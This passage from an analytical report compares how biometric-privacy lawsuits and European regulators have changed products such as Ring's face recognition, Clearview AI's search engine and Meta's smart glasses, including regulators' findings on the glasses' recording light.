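| Illinois | Anyone affected | $1,000 or $5,000 per person | Ring, Nest, Meta's face filters (2022) |
| Texas | The attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | Ring, Meta's face filters (2022) |
| Portland | Anyone injured | $1,000 per day of violation | Ring |

The same camera, sold by the same company at the same price, has face recognition in Indiana but not in neighboring Illinois. This is the clearest evidence in any of these disputes that a law changed a product. Technical trouble and a lack of demand cannot explain the difference, and neither can bad press, because readers in Indiana see the same headlines.

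The face filters in the table, which add cartoon ears and similar effects to a user's face, are a third example. Meta switched them off in its apps in Texas and Illinois in May 2022, three months after Texas sued it over photo tagging. Meta said that the filters did not recognise anyone and that it was only avoiding baseless lawsuits.

A company would do this because the expected damages can exceed the revenue from the feature. If Amazon turned on Familiar Faces for 100,000 cameras in Illinois, and each scanned 20 visitors who had not given written consent and who appeared on no other camera, two million people could claim at least $1,000 each, or $2 billion in total. If those customers paid $10 a month to subscribe, Amazon would take in $12 million a year, and most of them would subscribe even without the feature. A 1% chance of losing would have an expected cost of $20 million.

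Texas matters more for the wider question because only its attorney general can sue under its biometric law. Amazon withheld the feature from the second most populous state without facing a private claimant there. By the time it launched, Texas had collected $1.4 billion from Meta, and Google had agreed in 2025 to pay the state $1.375 billion over several privacy claims, some of them biometric. A law that a public official has enforced for such large sums seems to influence a company much as a private right of action does, but a law without that record may not. Colorado has required consent for collecting biometric data since July 2025, and its officials can enforce the rule, but Ring did not exclude the state.

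The history of Nest fits this less well. Google introduced the alerts in 2017, when Texas had never used its law, and reportedly excludes only Illinois. But in early 2018 it withheld from both states a feature that matched people's selfies with faces in paintings. Google evidently took the Texas law seriously in some products before the state began to sue.

Portland's ordinance prohibits private companies from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels, so it probably does not cover front porches. Amazon may have withheld the feature in Portland because it worried about cameras on small businesses, or because it decided that a city of some 630,000 people was not worth a legal dispute. Either way, the ordinance's vague boundary and daily damages were enough to keep the feature out of homes.

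Together the three places have about 13% of the US population. The rest of the country got the feature, including the visitor scanning that Amazon had judged too risky in Illinois. A Chicago resident who visits a sister in Milwaukee can be scanned at her door and will struggle to sue under BIPA, because the scan did not happen "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Facebook, by contrast, shut down photo tagging in every country. A photo network is harder to divide by location, because a picture uploaded in Ohio may show people from Illinois, whereas each doorbell stays at one known address.

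Smart glasses are more like the photo network. A maker that blocked face recognition for customers with Illinois addresses would still let a tourist from Iowa scan faces in Chicago, and BIPA protects those faces whoever is wearing the glasses. To comply, the glasses would have to stop scanning at the state line, which a maker could arrange using a phone's GPS. That would be awkward to explain to customers, and a mistake at the border could be expensive, so the company would have a stronger reason than Amazon to leave the feature out everywhere or ask Congress for a single national rule.

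### Clearview AI: a ban, then a share of the company

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. It copied billions of photos from websites, computed faceprints from them, and let customers upload a picture to find other pictures of the same person. After The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, Illinois residents sued under BIPA. That May, hoping to avoid an injunction, Clearview told the court that it would cancel all non-government accounts and every account in Illinois.

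The ACLU also sued Clearview in an Illinois state court, asking it to change its conduct instead of paying damages. Under the settlement of May 2022, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the state and local police, for five years, and to let Illinois residents ask it to block their faces from search results. Clearview did not admit liability, and its lawyers pointed out that it had already stopped selling the database to private firms, though it had done so because of a BIPA suit.

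The settlement's ban on sales to Illinois police is surprising, because BIPA exempts contractors working for state and local government. The ACLU therefore obtained a restriction that a judge might have refused to order after a trial. But the ban expires in 2027, and the settlement left Clearview free to sell to police forces in other states and to federal agencies, which were its main market.

The class action, which sought damages, ended with the class receiving a 23% stake in Clearview, which did not have the money for a normal settlement. The stake was worth about $51.75 million, based on the $225 million at which investors valued the company in January 2024. If Clearview's database held six million people from Illinois, the minimum damages would have been $6 billion, about 27 times that valuation. Class members will receive money if the company goes public or is sold, or if a court-appointed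 representative sells the stake or takes a share of revenue instead. A federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement in March 2025.

Attorneys general from 22 states had objected that the deal did not restrict Clearview's conduct and gave its victims a financial interest in its success. The second objection is hard to answer, because class members may receive more money if Clearview sells more searches. The lawyers could reply that the alternative was a judgment against a bankrupt company, whose database might have been sold to the highest bidder. That is a fair defence of the deal as a way to pay the class, but it does not show that the deal protects them.

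The ACLU got limits on Clearview's conduct but no damages, while the class got only a possible payment. The Clearview cases also show that increasing potential damages has no further deterrent effect once they exceed everything a company owns. A start-up selling face-recognising glasses might therefore take a risk that Amazon would not.

### Two rulings on Messenger voiceprints

In 2026, federal judges in the Northern District of California ruled on two suits alleging that Meta had collected voiceprints from users of Messenger, its chat and calling app. The rulings allow an unusually direct comparison between two states' laws.

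Law360 reported that a judge, in a ruling unsealed on June 25, let an Illinois woman's BIPA claims go forward because it was still in dispute whether her recordings could identify her. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026) confirms that the case concerns Messenger. The case is probably *Delgado v. Meta*, which Loevy lists as a pending voiceprint class action in the same court.

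On September 15, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed an anti-hacking claim by Nicholas Robinson, a Californian who alleged that Meta had taken his voiceprint when he made a call. Breyer held that Robinson had consented to the alleged collection by accepting Meta's terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026).

An anti-hacking law punishes people who get into a computer or its data without permission, so a general permission in the terms of service can defeat the claim. BIPA's requirement of written notice and a release is harder to satisfy, and accepting a social network's terms would rarely be enough unless the terms described the voiceprint. California's consumer privacy law also covers biometric data, but individuals can sue under it only over data breaches. Robinson probably chose an anti-hacking law because he had few other claims available.

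The comparison is not perfect. The Illinois case had reached a dispute over evidence, and may still fail if Meta shows that its recordings could not identify anyone. The alleged conduct was the same in both cases, but Robinson lost before any question of evidence arose and so had no chance to prove it.

Meta has tried to avoid BIPA by arguing that California law, which its terms specify, should apply to people in Illinois too. Donato rejected the argument in the photo-tagging case, and in February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois, Nancy Rosenstengel, rejected it again in a suit over the face filters in Messenger and Messenger Kids. She found California's privacy law an inferior substitute for BIPA, according to Law360's *Hartman et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. These rulings help explain why companies withhold features from Illinois, since they would have much less reason to if their terms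 could opt them out of BIPA.

Neither Messenger ruling settles what happens to a bystander whose voice reaches Meta through someone else's glasses. Breyer's reason for dismissing the case would not apply to a bystander who had never accepted Meta's terms. But an anti-hacking law would also be a poor fit, since nobody broke into the bystander's computer. A Californian bystander would have to rely on the wiretap laws and prove that the conversation was confidential. In Illinois, the bystander would need to prove only that Meta had made a voiceprint without a release.

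## What regulators and legislatures did about the same devices

No report has yet attributed any change in Meta's glasses to the lawsuits. European regulators got one change, a larger recording light, before anyone had sued.

### The recording light

Meta, then still called Facebook, began selling its first smart glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, in September 2021. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises the company for the whole European Union because its European headquarters are in Dublin. Italy's authority, the Garante, therefore sent its questions about the glasses to the DPC, according to JURIST's *Italy data protection authority asks Facebook to clarify privacy implications* (2021).

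On September 17 the DPC published both authorities' concerns in its *Data Protection Commission statement concerning Facebook View (glasses)* (2021). People can generally see a phone when someone films with it, but the glasses had only "a very small indicator light". Facebook and Ray-Ban had not shown that they had tested the light thoroughly in the field. The authorities asked Facebook to prove that it worked and to run a campaign telling the public about it. Silicon Republic reported that television and radio advertisements later explained how to tell when the glasses were recording.

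Meta changed the light on its next model, Ray-Ban Meta, announced in September 2023. The light's diameter grew from 0.9 mm to 2 mm, which made its area about five times larger. It now blinked, and the glasses would not record if something covered it. Meta presents these changes as part of its "privacy-first approach", but *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026), an article for the German newsroom Correctiv, links the larger light to criticism that the Irish authority had raised at EU level. Regulators apparently got the larger light without a fine. The change took two years, though, and helped only the people around new glasses, since a software update can't enlarge the light on older ones.

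Some wearers then learned to cover or disable the glasses' recording light. In January 2026 the BBC found dozens of male influencers secretly filming women with the glasses, as Barnes & Thornburg recount. A video of one woman that included her phone number reached 1.3 million views on TikTok. None of the women who spoke to the BBC had noticed the light, and the BBC found several online videos on how to cover or disable it. Other people sold the removal of the light as a service, according to *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings* (Sweezy, 2026).

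Hamburg's data protection authority, which handles Meta's services within Germany, tested the glasses in a laboratory and published a 53-page report on September 10, 2026. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) describes two weaknesses in the recording light. Certain stickers and paints hid the light from outside but let in enough daylight to keep the sensor from detecting a cover. The glasses also checked for a cover only when a video began, so a wearer could start filming and then cover the light with a finger.

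Meta had closed some of these gaps by then. Its July update made second-generation cameras shut off after tampering, according to Moon's *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses* (2026) and Hutchinson's *Meta addresses LED tampering on its AI glasses* (2026). On August 27 Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables division, announced that the camera would also stop if someone covered the light during a recording. TNW's *Meta's glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED* called this the second fix in two months. A translucent sticker may still work, because the same sensor would presumably miss it during recording too.

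Meta had disabled thousands of users' cameras by early September, according to *Meta Glasses Users Are Getting Their Cameras Bricked After Tampering With LED* (Maxwell, 2026). That is a tiny share of the millions of pairs sold, but the figure includes only the tampering that Meta's software caught.

Even an intact light may not warn people. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that 61% of adults surveyed by HateAid, a German nonprofit, did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid has an interest in the result because it wants Germany to ban sales of one of the models, but the figures fit what the women told the BBC.

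German authorities disagree about how visible the light is, which matters because German law bans devices that look like everyday objects and are designed to record people secretly. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that enforces the ban, inspected several models and saw no grounds for a ban because it concluded that an uninvolved person could clearly see the light from up to five metres away. Hamburg found the light hard to see in many settings, especially in sunshine, and noticeable mainly to people standing close and looking almost straight at the frame.

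Outsiders cannot easily check either finding. The Bundesnetzagentur refused to show Correctiv its records, and Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, notes that Hamburg's report is unclear about which distances and angles were tested.

The Bundesnetzagentur's reasoning is weakest when the wearer asks the AI a question. Hamburg confirmed that the light on the 2023 model glows only faintly at that point, and that on the second generation it does not come on at all, so it cannot be visible from five metres. In August HateAid filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors in Frankfurt against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers. HateAid asked for a ban on that second-generation model, the "Wayfarer – Gen 2", in *Big Brother is watching* (2026).

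### Europe after the reports from Kenya

The Swedish reports about Sama's workers first prompted letters from politicians. Two Italian members of the European Parliament wrote to the Irish regulator in March 2026. Other members pressed the European Commission over the transfer of Europeans' data to Kenya, according to Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to send personal data abroad only if the destination protects it adequately or the company adds safeguards, such as approved contract terms. By early December, no authority had reported a finding on the human review.

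Regulators wrote more about whether anyone may lawfully record bystanders. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, the controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) needs a legal basis. The two relevant bases are consent and a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the person recorded. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify people, with narrow exceptions. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity.

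Hamburg's regulator applied these rules to the glasses. A grandparent filming a birthday party is exempt. A commuter whose AI assistant analyses strangers on a train is closer to somebody wearing a body camera, and so becomes a controller. Consent requires telling people before recording them, and a faint light does not do that. Wearers usually cannot rely on legitimate interest either, because the glasses can film without anyone noticing. The regulator thought a blind wearer who needs the camera to get around might sometimes have a strong enough interest, but each case would have to be assessed individually.

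Since May 2025, Meta has trained its AI on European users' interactions unless they object. The Hamburg regulator considers the household exemption lost once a wearer's recordings can be used for this training. The wearer and Meta then become joint controllers under Article 26 of the GDPR, and both need a legal basis for using bystanders' data, which the regulator found they generally lack.

In 2025, a court in Cologne had allowed Meta to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but those users had accounts, had published the posts themselves, and could object beforehand. Bystanders can object only through a more cumbersome process that does not work retroactively. In the American suits over the glasses, bystanders have to show that they belong to a class, whereas Hamburg reached its conclusion without identifying anyone in the footage.

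Under Hamburg's reasoning, ordinary wearers are also responsible. Someone who never changed the training setting could breach the GDPR by asking the glasses about a busy street. Regulators are unlikely to pursue millions of such people, so the rule will matter only if they hold Meta responsible for its share.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, put more of the responsibility on makers. It wrote in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on October 13, that a company may be a controller when its AI analyses a camera image with other people in it. Such companies "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their own duties, including informing the people recorded. By contrast, a Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company's terms of service make users responsible for complying with the law. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says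 smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, adds that AI training on bystanders' images must meet a demanding test under the GDPR.

According to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*, the EDPB also wanted bright lights, audio signals or voice cues. A sound would reach people who are not facing the wearer. France's regulator, the CNIL, had gone further in June, writing that such warnings "have only a limited range and therefore appear insufficient".

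The EDPB's statement is not binding, and Hamburg's report did not order Meta to do anything. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be about $6.6 billion based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. That is ten times the Facebook settlement in Illinois. But the Irish regulator normally leads cases against Meta, and as of early December there were no reports of any authority fining the company over the glasses.

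On November 24 the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued EssilorLuxottica in Berlin and said it would take similar action against Meta, according to Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026). The federation argues that the companies did not adequately warn buyers that they could breach the GDPR by wearing the glasses. The advertising claim in *Bartone* is nearly the reverse, since the American buyers say Meta exposed their own data.

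Two days later Dutch groups, including the consumer organisation Consumentenbond, asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses. They also want changes to glasses already in use and a ban on training AI with recordings of people in the Netherlands. The court is due to rule by December 24. The Dutch regulator had just examined six models and advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for the time being. The eyewear chain Hans Anders had also stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in its Dutch and Belgian shops.

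These cases ask for changes to the product because plaintiffs can win little money under the GDPR. Individuals can claim compensation, but they have to prove harm, and the regulation sets no fixed sum per violation. European consumer groups therefore have less reason than American class-action lawyers to give up product changes in exchange for a larger settlement fund.

### Features that differ in Europe

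Meta's AI assistant reached its glasses in France, Italy, Ireland and Spain in November 2024, more than a year after Meta announced the glasses. Part of the delay came from a dispute over AI training, and none of it concerned bystanders. In June 2024, Meta postponed the assistant's European launch after the Irish regulator asked it to hold off training on Europeans' posts.

The other differences protect wearers. Europeans can refuse to have Meta store their voice recordings and can object to training. During Hamburg's investigation, Meta added a button for deleting all chats with the AI, but nothing shows that the investigation prompted it. Hamburg found that the questions from those chats remained in a separate log, which wearers had to clear themselves. Refusing storage also did not delete recordings that Meta already had.

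EU governments may weaken the rule that troubles Meta most. On October 21 the Council, which represents them, backed a revision of the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for training AI. The Council removed the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed, so a company could sometimes continue despite an objection. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this would let companies "continue training without obstacles". That may overstate it, since a company relying on legitimate interest normally has to weigh it against people's rights, and Hamburg thought bystanders' rights would usually outweigh it. The European Parliament must also agree before the text becomes law.

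Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position on smart glasses. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, acknowledged in early December that safeguards were needed but said she was confident in the existing rules.

### The FTC and Texas

In February, EPIC (2026) asked the FTC and regulators in nine US states, including California, Colorado and Oregon, to stop face recognition in Meta's glasses. By early December, no FTC complaint or order over smart glasses had been reported.

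The agency had the means to act. Its Facebook order already required reviews of new products, and its Alexa order had dealt with recordings kept after users asked to delete them. The agency could also have challenged the slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you" as deceptive. Unlike the buyers in *Bartone*, it would not have had to prove that anyone relied on the advertising or lost money.

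Two Democratic senators opened an inquiry into allegations that Meta's AI glasses capture sensitive images without consent and that the company trains its AI on them, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. Senators in the minority can rarely compel a company to answer their questions.

Texas sued Google twice in 2022. One suit accused the company of misleading people about location tracking and private browsing. The other, brought under the biometric law Texas also used against Meta, alleged that Google Photos, Google Assistant and a Nest device with a camera had captured Texans' faceprints and voiceprints without consent. The state stressed that these Texans included people who had never used Google's products. A class defined by customer accounts would have left them out.

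Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to settle both suits. That is about 20 times what it later paid to settle the private suit over Google Assistant, although the Texas cases covered many more products. None of the Texas settlement went to the people Google had allegedly recorded. Google admitted no wrongdoing and, as in the private settlement, accepted no new limits on what it could do. It said the deal required no new changes to its products because it had changed the policies in question long before.

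### State bills on smart glasses

At least ten states considered bills in 2026 that mentioned AI glasses or smart glasses, according to LexisNexis' *Privacy Concerns about Smart Glasses Catch Legislators' Eyes* (2026). Most of the bills would only keep the glasses out of schools, though California and Louisiana went further.

| Bill | Rule for the person recording | Rule for the hardware | Status in late April 2026 |
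|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1130 | A crime to record someone at a business where they reasonably expect privacy, without explicit consent | Nobody may disable a recording light, or make, sell or use technology for disabling one | Introduced |
| Louisiana HB 410 | Notify everyone before recording a private conversation face to face | None | Passed by the House |
| Utah HB 42 | No smart glasses in schools | None | Enacted |

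SB 1130 is the only one of the three that deals with device design. It would make selling light-removal services much riskier. But as LexisNexis describes it, the bill protects an existing indicator light and doesn't require one, so a maker could comply by selling glasses with no light. It is unclear whether the bill would cover Meta's own decision to leave the light off for AI questions.

A Meta spokesperson responding to the bill told WIRED that the light makes it "unequivocally clear that content is being captured". This claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's 2025 paper, which explained why the light would not signal when the AI uses the camera.

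Louisiana's bill would let people sue for damages, court costs and legal fees, but only against the person who recorded them. It would require notice but not consent, so someone who objects can only stop talking. It exempts public meetings, recordings made as evidence, and people recording in their own homes. Because of the last exemption, the bill would not protect visitors from being recorded by a homeowner wearing the glasses. The Louisiana Press Association opposed the bill because it could hinder reporters.

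None of these bills regulates what happens to a recording after the maker receives it. They respond to influencers who film strangers, and a maker could comply with all of them while still sending pictures to contractors and using those pictures to train AI.

### Attempts to limit private suits

Other lawmakers have tried to limit the suits. Illinois reduced BIPA damages in 2024. In California, Senator Anna Caballero introduced SB 690 in 2025 after a wave of CIPA suits over tracking tools on company websites. The bill would have exempted recording for a "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's main prohibitions, including sections 631 and 632.

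The exemption would have applied to much more than websites. Otter could have argued that training its models on meetings was a business purpose, and Meta could have made the same argument about bystanders' conversations. The California Senate passed the bill unanimously in June 2025, but the Assembly postponed it to 2026. According to Duane Morris, the version that passed is much narrower. It restricts private suits over tracking pixels under a different section, which leaves the main claims against note-takers and glasses in place.

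Congress could override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. Even if the ban had passed, its effect on these suits would have been uncertain, because it exempted laws that apply to everyone and neither BIPA nor CIPA mentions AI. A company would have had to persuade a court that applying BIPA's 2008 consent rule to face recognition amounts to regulating AI.

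In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a bill overriding those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to win each case.

A federal privacy law would threaten BIPA more directly than a ban on AI laws would. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved in 2022, would have replaced most state privacy laws with federal rules. Its sponsors exempted BIPA, and the full House never voted on the bill. As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden BIPA or CIPA, and suits under both were continuing.

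A federal law could copy BIPA's consent rule and still end the Illinois suits if it overrode the state law and left enforcement to the FTC. Bystanders would keep their rights but would depend for enforcement on the FTC, which has not publicly acted on smart glasses.

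## Do lawsuits change designs more than regulation does?

Companies changed their products in most of the disputes described so far, but courts and settlements seldom required the changes. The table lists the main design change in each dispute and the other pressures on the company at the time. "Launch to change" is the time from the product's first release to the design change, and a dash means no change has been reported.

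| Product | Law used | Money | Design change | Launch to change | Other pressures | Whole US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook photo tagging | BIPA; FTC order; Texas biometric law | $650 million; part of $5 billion; $1.4 billion | Opt-in, then shutdown | 9 years, 11 years | Press, leaked documents, fear of new rules | Yes, worldwide |
| BNSF fingerprint scanners | BIPA | $75 million | None reported | – | None reported | – |
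| Siri | Wiretap laws | $95 million | Human review paused, then opt-in | 8 years | Press | Yes, worldwide |
| Google Assistant | Wiretap and consumer laws | $68 million | Users asked to confirm human review | 3 years | Press, Hamburg regulator | Yes |
| Alexa | Wiretap and consumer laws; children's privacy law (FTC) | $25 million, to the FTC | Opt-out from human review; deletion of children's data | 5 years, 9 years | Press | Yes |
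| Otter, Fireflies, Granola | Wiretap laws, BIPA | None so far | None reported | – | Business customers | – |
| Meta's glasses: use of recordings | Consumer and wiretap laws | None so far | None to human review | – | Press, European regulators | – |
| Meta's glasses: recording light | GDPR | None | Larger light | 2 years | Redesign for a new model | Yes, on new models |
| Meta's NameTag | None before deletion | None | Code deleted | Never launched | Press, campaigners | Yes |
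| Ring's Familiar Faces | BIPA, Texas law, Portland ordinance | None reported | Withheld in three places | At launch | None that differ by state | No |
| Clearview AI | BIPA | 23% of the company | Private sales ended; no sales in Illinois for five years | Four months after press exposure | Press | Private sales only |

Suits that ended in a payment mostly led companies to ask for consent and publish explanations. Facebook had to ask users before recognising their faces, and Apple had to publish a web page about a setting it already offered. The laws lead to this result because BIPA and the wiretap laws forbid companies to collect certain data without consent, so the cheapest way to comply is usually to ask for consent and keep the feature.

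A company cannot use its app to ask for consent from a visitor on a doorstep who has never opened it. Faced with this problem, Amazon and Google switched face recognition off where the law applied and kept it everywhere else. Complete shutdowns are rarer. Facebook ended photo tagging and Clearview ended private sales, both under heavy criticism in the press and in court.

Lawsuits have done much less to change the later steps in handling a recording, which are storage, human review and training. The class settlements made Facebook and Apple delete old data but set few limits on how they could use data from people who consented. The only hardware change in the table, the larger recording light, followed questions from European regulators, who imposed no fine.

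The older products changed three to eleven years after launch, when millions of people were already using them. Amazon withheld Familiar Faces from Illinois on the day it launched elsewhere, after Facebook had paid. Lawsuits may therefore change the next company's product more than the one in court. This effect is hard to measure because features that engineers drop during planning leave no public trace. The table misses them, so it probably understates deterrence. It also consists mostly of famous products, which attract the most press, so it may overstate the influence of journalists.

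Changes that followed bad press usually reached every user, while the change best explained by liability applied only in certain states. Lawyers often predict instead that a company selling in many places will adopt the strictest rule everywhere, which they call the California effect. Frankenreiter, in *The Missing “California Effect” in Data Privacy Law*, notes that many scholars assume the effect exists, although evidence for it is scarce. Doorbell cameras are a clear exception to it.

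### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when lawsuits control risk better than rules do. He compared liability, which makes a company pay after it has done harm, with regulation, which tells it beforehand what to do. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether the people harmed would sue, and what each system costs to run.

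A simplified version of the argument uses the cost of a precaution (C), the harm it would prevent (H), and the chance that the people harmed will sue and collect (q). Society gains from the precaution if C is less than H. A company that faces only lawsuits will take it if

C < q × H

and if the company owns less than H, the most it can lose is what it owns. Suppose that blurring faces before a picture leaves the phone would cost a maker of glasses $4 million and prevent $10 million of harm to bystanders. If one bystander in five collects, the maker expects to pay $2 million and does not blur.

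Statutory damages can close this gap, since an award of five times the harm would restore the incentive. This is the best justification for paying $1,000 to someone with no measurable loss.

A regulator could order the blurring, but it would have to estimate the costs and harms of every device. A single rule would be too strict for some devices and too lax for others. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally an advantage.

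Makers of AI wearables know far more about the risks than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. Amazon had measured how often Alexa woke by mistake, while Hamburg's regulator needed a laboratory to learn which stickers would hide the light on Meta's glasses. But a judge or jury also has to understand the technology. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013) that courts' mistakes make suits unpredictable and discourage useful products. They suggest sometimes inspecting a risk beforehand, setting a standard, and barring suits against companies that meet it.

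BIPA's history supports the argument that regulation gives companies clearer rules than lawsuits do, since employers could not predict what they owed between the *Cothron* ruling and the 2024 amendment. A standard would have been clearer, but its quality would have depended on the judgment of the officials writing it, and two German authorities disagreed about whether people can see the light on Meta's glasses.

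Companies that make AI wearables differ in their ability to pay damages. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, so it could pay any plausible award over its glasses. A start-up selling pendants could not, and the Clearview cases showed that larger damages do not deter a company that cannot pay them.

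Liability fails bystanders because they are unlikely to sue. They seldom learn of accidental recordings, which a wearer can find in the app's log. A suit is more likely when a device leaves a record of who was there, as AI note-takers do.

Administrative costs are harder to compare. A lawsuit costs nothing until somebody files it, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. China's industry ministry had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps for privacy by June 2022 and removed at least 3,000 of them from app stores, according to *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (2025). But American class actions are slow and expensive. Facebook's Illinois users waited nearly six years from filing to an approved settlement, and their lawyers took 15% of the fund. The FTC takes an average of 294 days to complete an investigation under the children's privacy law, according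 to the same paper.

Together, the tests favour liability for a wearer's complaint against a large maker and regulation for most harm to bystanders. In an earlier version of the paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) concluded that officials should directly control activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Like pollution, recording bystanders does a little harm to each of many people, who cannot easily trace the harm to its source.

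### What the studies of BIPA measured

There is little direct evidence on whether lawsuits change designs, because the main studies of BIPA count lawsuits and payments, not product changes. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) covers 909 BIPA cases filed in federal court between January 2015 and September 2024. Filings rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020, after the *Rosenbach* ruling let people sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Workers brought 58% of the cases. Among consumer suits, 84% involved face geometry and 13% voiceprints. TikTok paid $92 million over face scans, and the dating apps Bumble and Badoo paid $40 million, but the study does not trace what those apps did afterwards.

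Filings also fell when the legislature reduced damages. TMA News' *Illinois’ Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings* cites a count by the law firm Duane Morris of 427 BIPA suits in 2024 and 150 in 2025. These counts overstate the drop because lawyers had rushed to file before the governor signed the amendment. Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) reports that lawyers also attributed the drop to other causes. The figures show, unsurprisingly, that plaintiffs' lawyers respond to money.

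Most of the evidence that companies respond to BIPA comes from its critics. The think tank ITIF, which opposes the law, wrote in *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024) that it had led companies to limit the technology they offer in Illinois or leave the state. In Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience*, the marketing professor Anja Lambrecht cites Google's Nest cameras and Meta's filters as examples of such limits, and argues that consumers lose when they cannot use features they value. Analysis Group sells expert evidence for such lawsuits, and a few examples cannot show how common the practice is. Still, opponents have no reason to invent a deterrent effect that BIPA's supporters would welcome.

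Ring's Familiar Faces feature offers a rough test of whether the amendment weakened that effect. Amazon launched it in December 2025, 16 months after Illinois limited each person to one recovery, and still excluded the state. The risk of paying one recovery per person was apparently enough to keep the feature out, at least for software that scans every visitor.

### Hospital websites

Hospitals provide the closest thing to an experiment on this question. Many put tracking pixels, pieces of code that send companies such as Meta and Google data on what visitors do, on their websites. Patients sued under wiretap and privacy laws, as they have over AI products, and federal regulators objected at about the same time.

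Bloomberg Government's *Lawsuits, HHS Pressure Drive Drop in Pixel Use on Health Sites* (2025) reports that over 98% of US hospitals used tracking pixels in 2021, 55% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, settled an early suit for $18 million in 2022, and hundreds of similar federal suits followed. In December 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services warned that some tracking broke federal health privacy rules. A court later struck down part of that guidance, but hospitals kept removing pixels. This suggests that the suits had an effect of their own, since the ruling weakened only the regulator.

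These figures are less reliable than they seem. The 2021 figure comes from an academic study, but the later ones come from Jenny Bristow, whose firm sells marketing services to healthcare providers. Bristow also says that 28% of providers had removed all their pixels by 2025. If only 30% still used any, about 70% should have removed them, so the two figures must measure different things.

Academic studies found less change, though their data end earlier. *Beyond the click* (Atasoy, McDonough and Zhang, 2025) used archived copies of hospital websites from 2012 to 2023 and found third-party pixels in 66% of its yearly observations. It concluded that "voluntary curtailment has not occurred". *User Information Sharing and Hospital Website Privacy Policies* (2024) studied 100 hospitals and found that 96% exposed visitors to some kind of third-party tracking. All these results could fit either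 a sharp fall in pixel use after 2023 or a partial clean-up in which hospitals removed the riskiest pixels and kept the rest.

Reporters also acted before many of the lawyers did. Most of the hospitals named in an investigation by the news site The Markup removed Meta's pixel from their patient portals after Markup reporters contacted them, according to Popular Science's *Hospital patients say a Facebook-linked ad tool violated their privacy*, an article about two lawsuits that followed the investigation.

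*PixelConfig* (Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq, 2026) examined how websites set up Meta's pixel, using archived code from 2017 to 2024 for 18,000 health-related websites and a comparison group of 10,000 leading sites. Features that Meta turned on by default, such as recording which buttons people click, reached up to 98.4% of sites. In 2023 Meta introduced a restricted mode that is supposed to send it less information. This mode reached 34.3% of health sites and 8.7% of the others, and Meta usually turned it on. Some sensitive information still got through on sites with the restricted mode.

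Thousands of hospitals had legal reasons to limit the pixel, yet most kept the settings Meta had chosen. People who wear AI devices are even less likely to change a default to protect strangers. A law that puts the burden on wearers, as Meta's terms do, will therefore probably change less than one that applies to the maker.

### Evidence on regulators

The effects of regulation are better documented than those of lawsuits, though mostly for websites. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* cites studies that linked enforcement of privacy laws to better privacy policies and fewer tracking cookies. These changes are modest, like the disclosures and consent screens that lawsuits produce.

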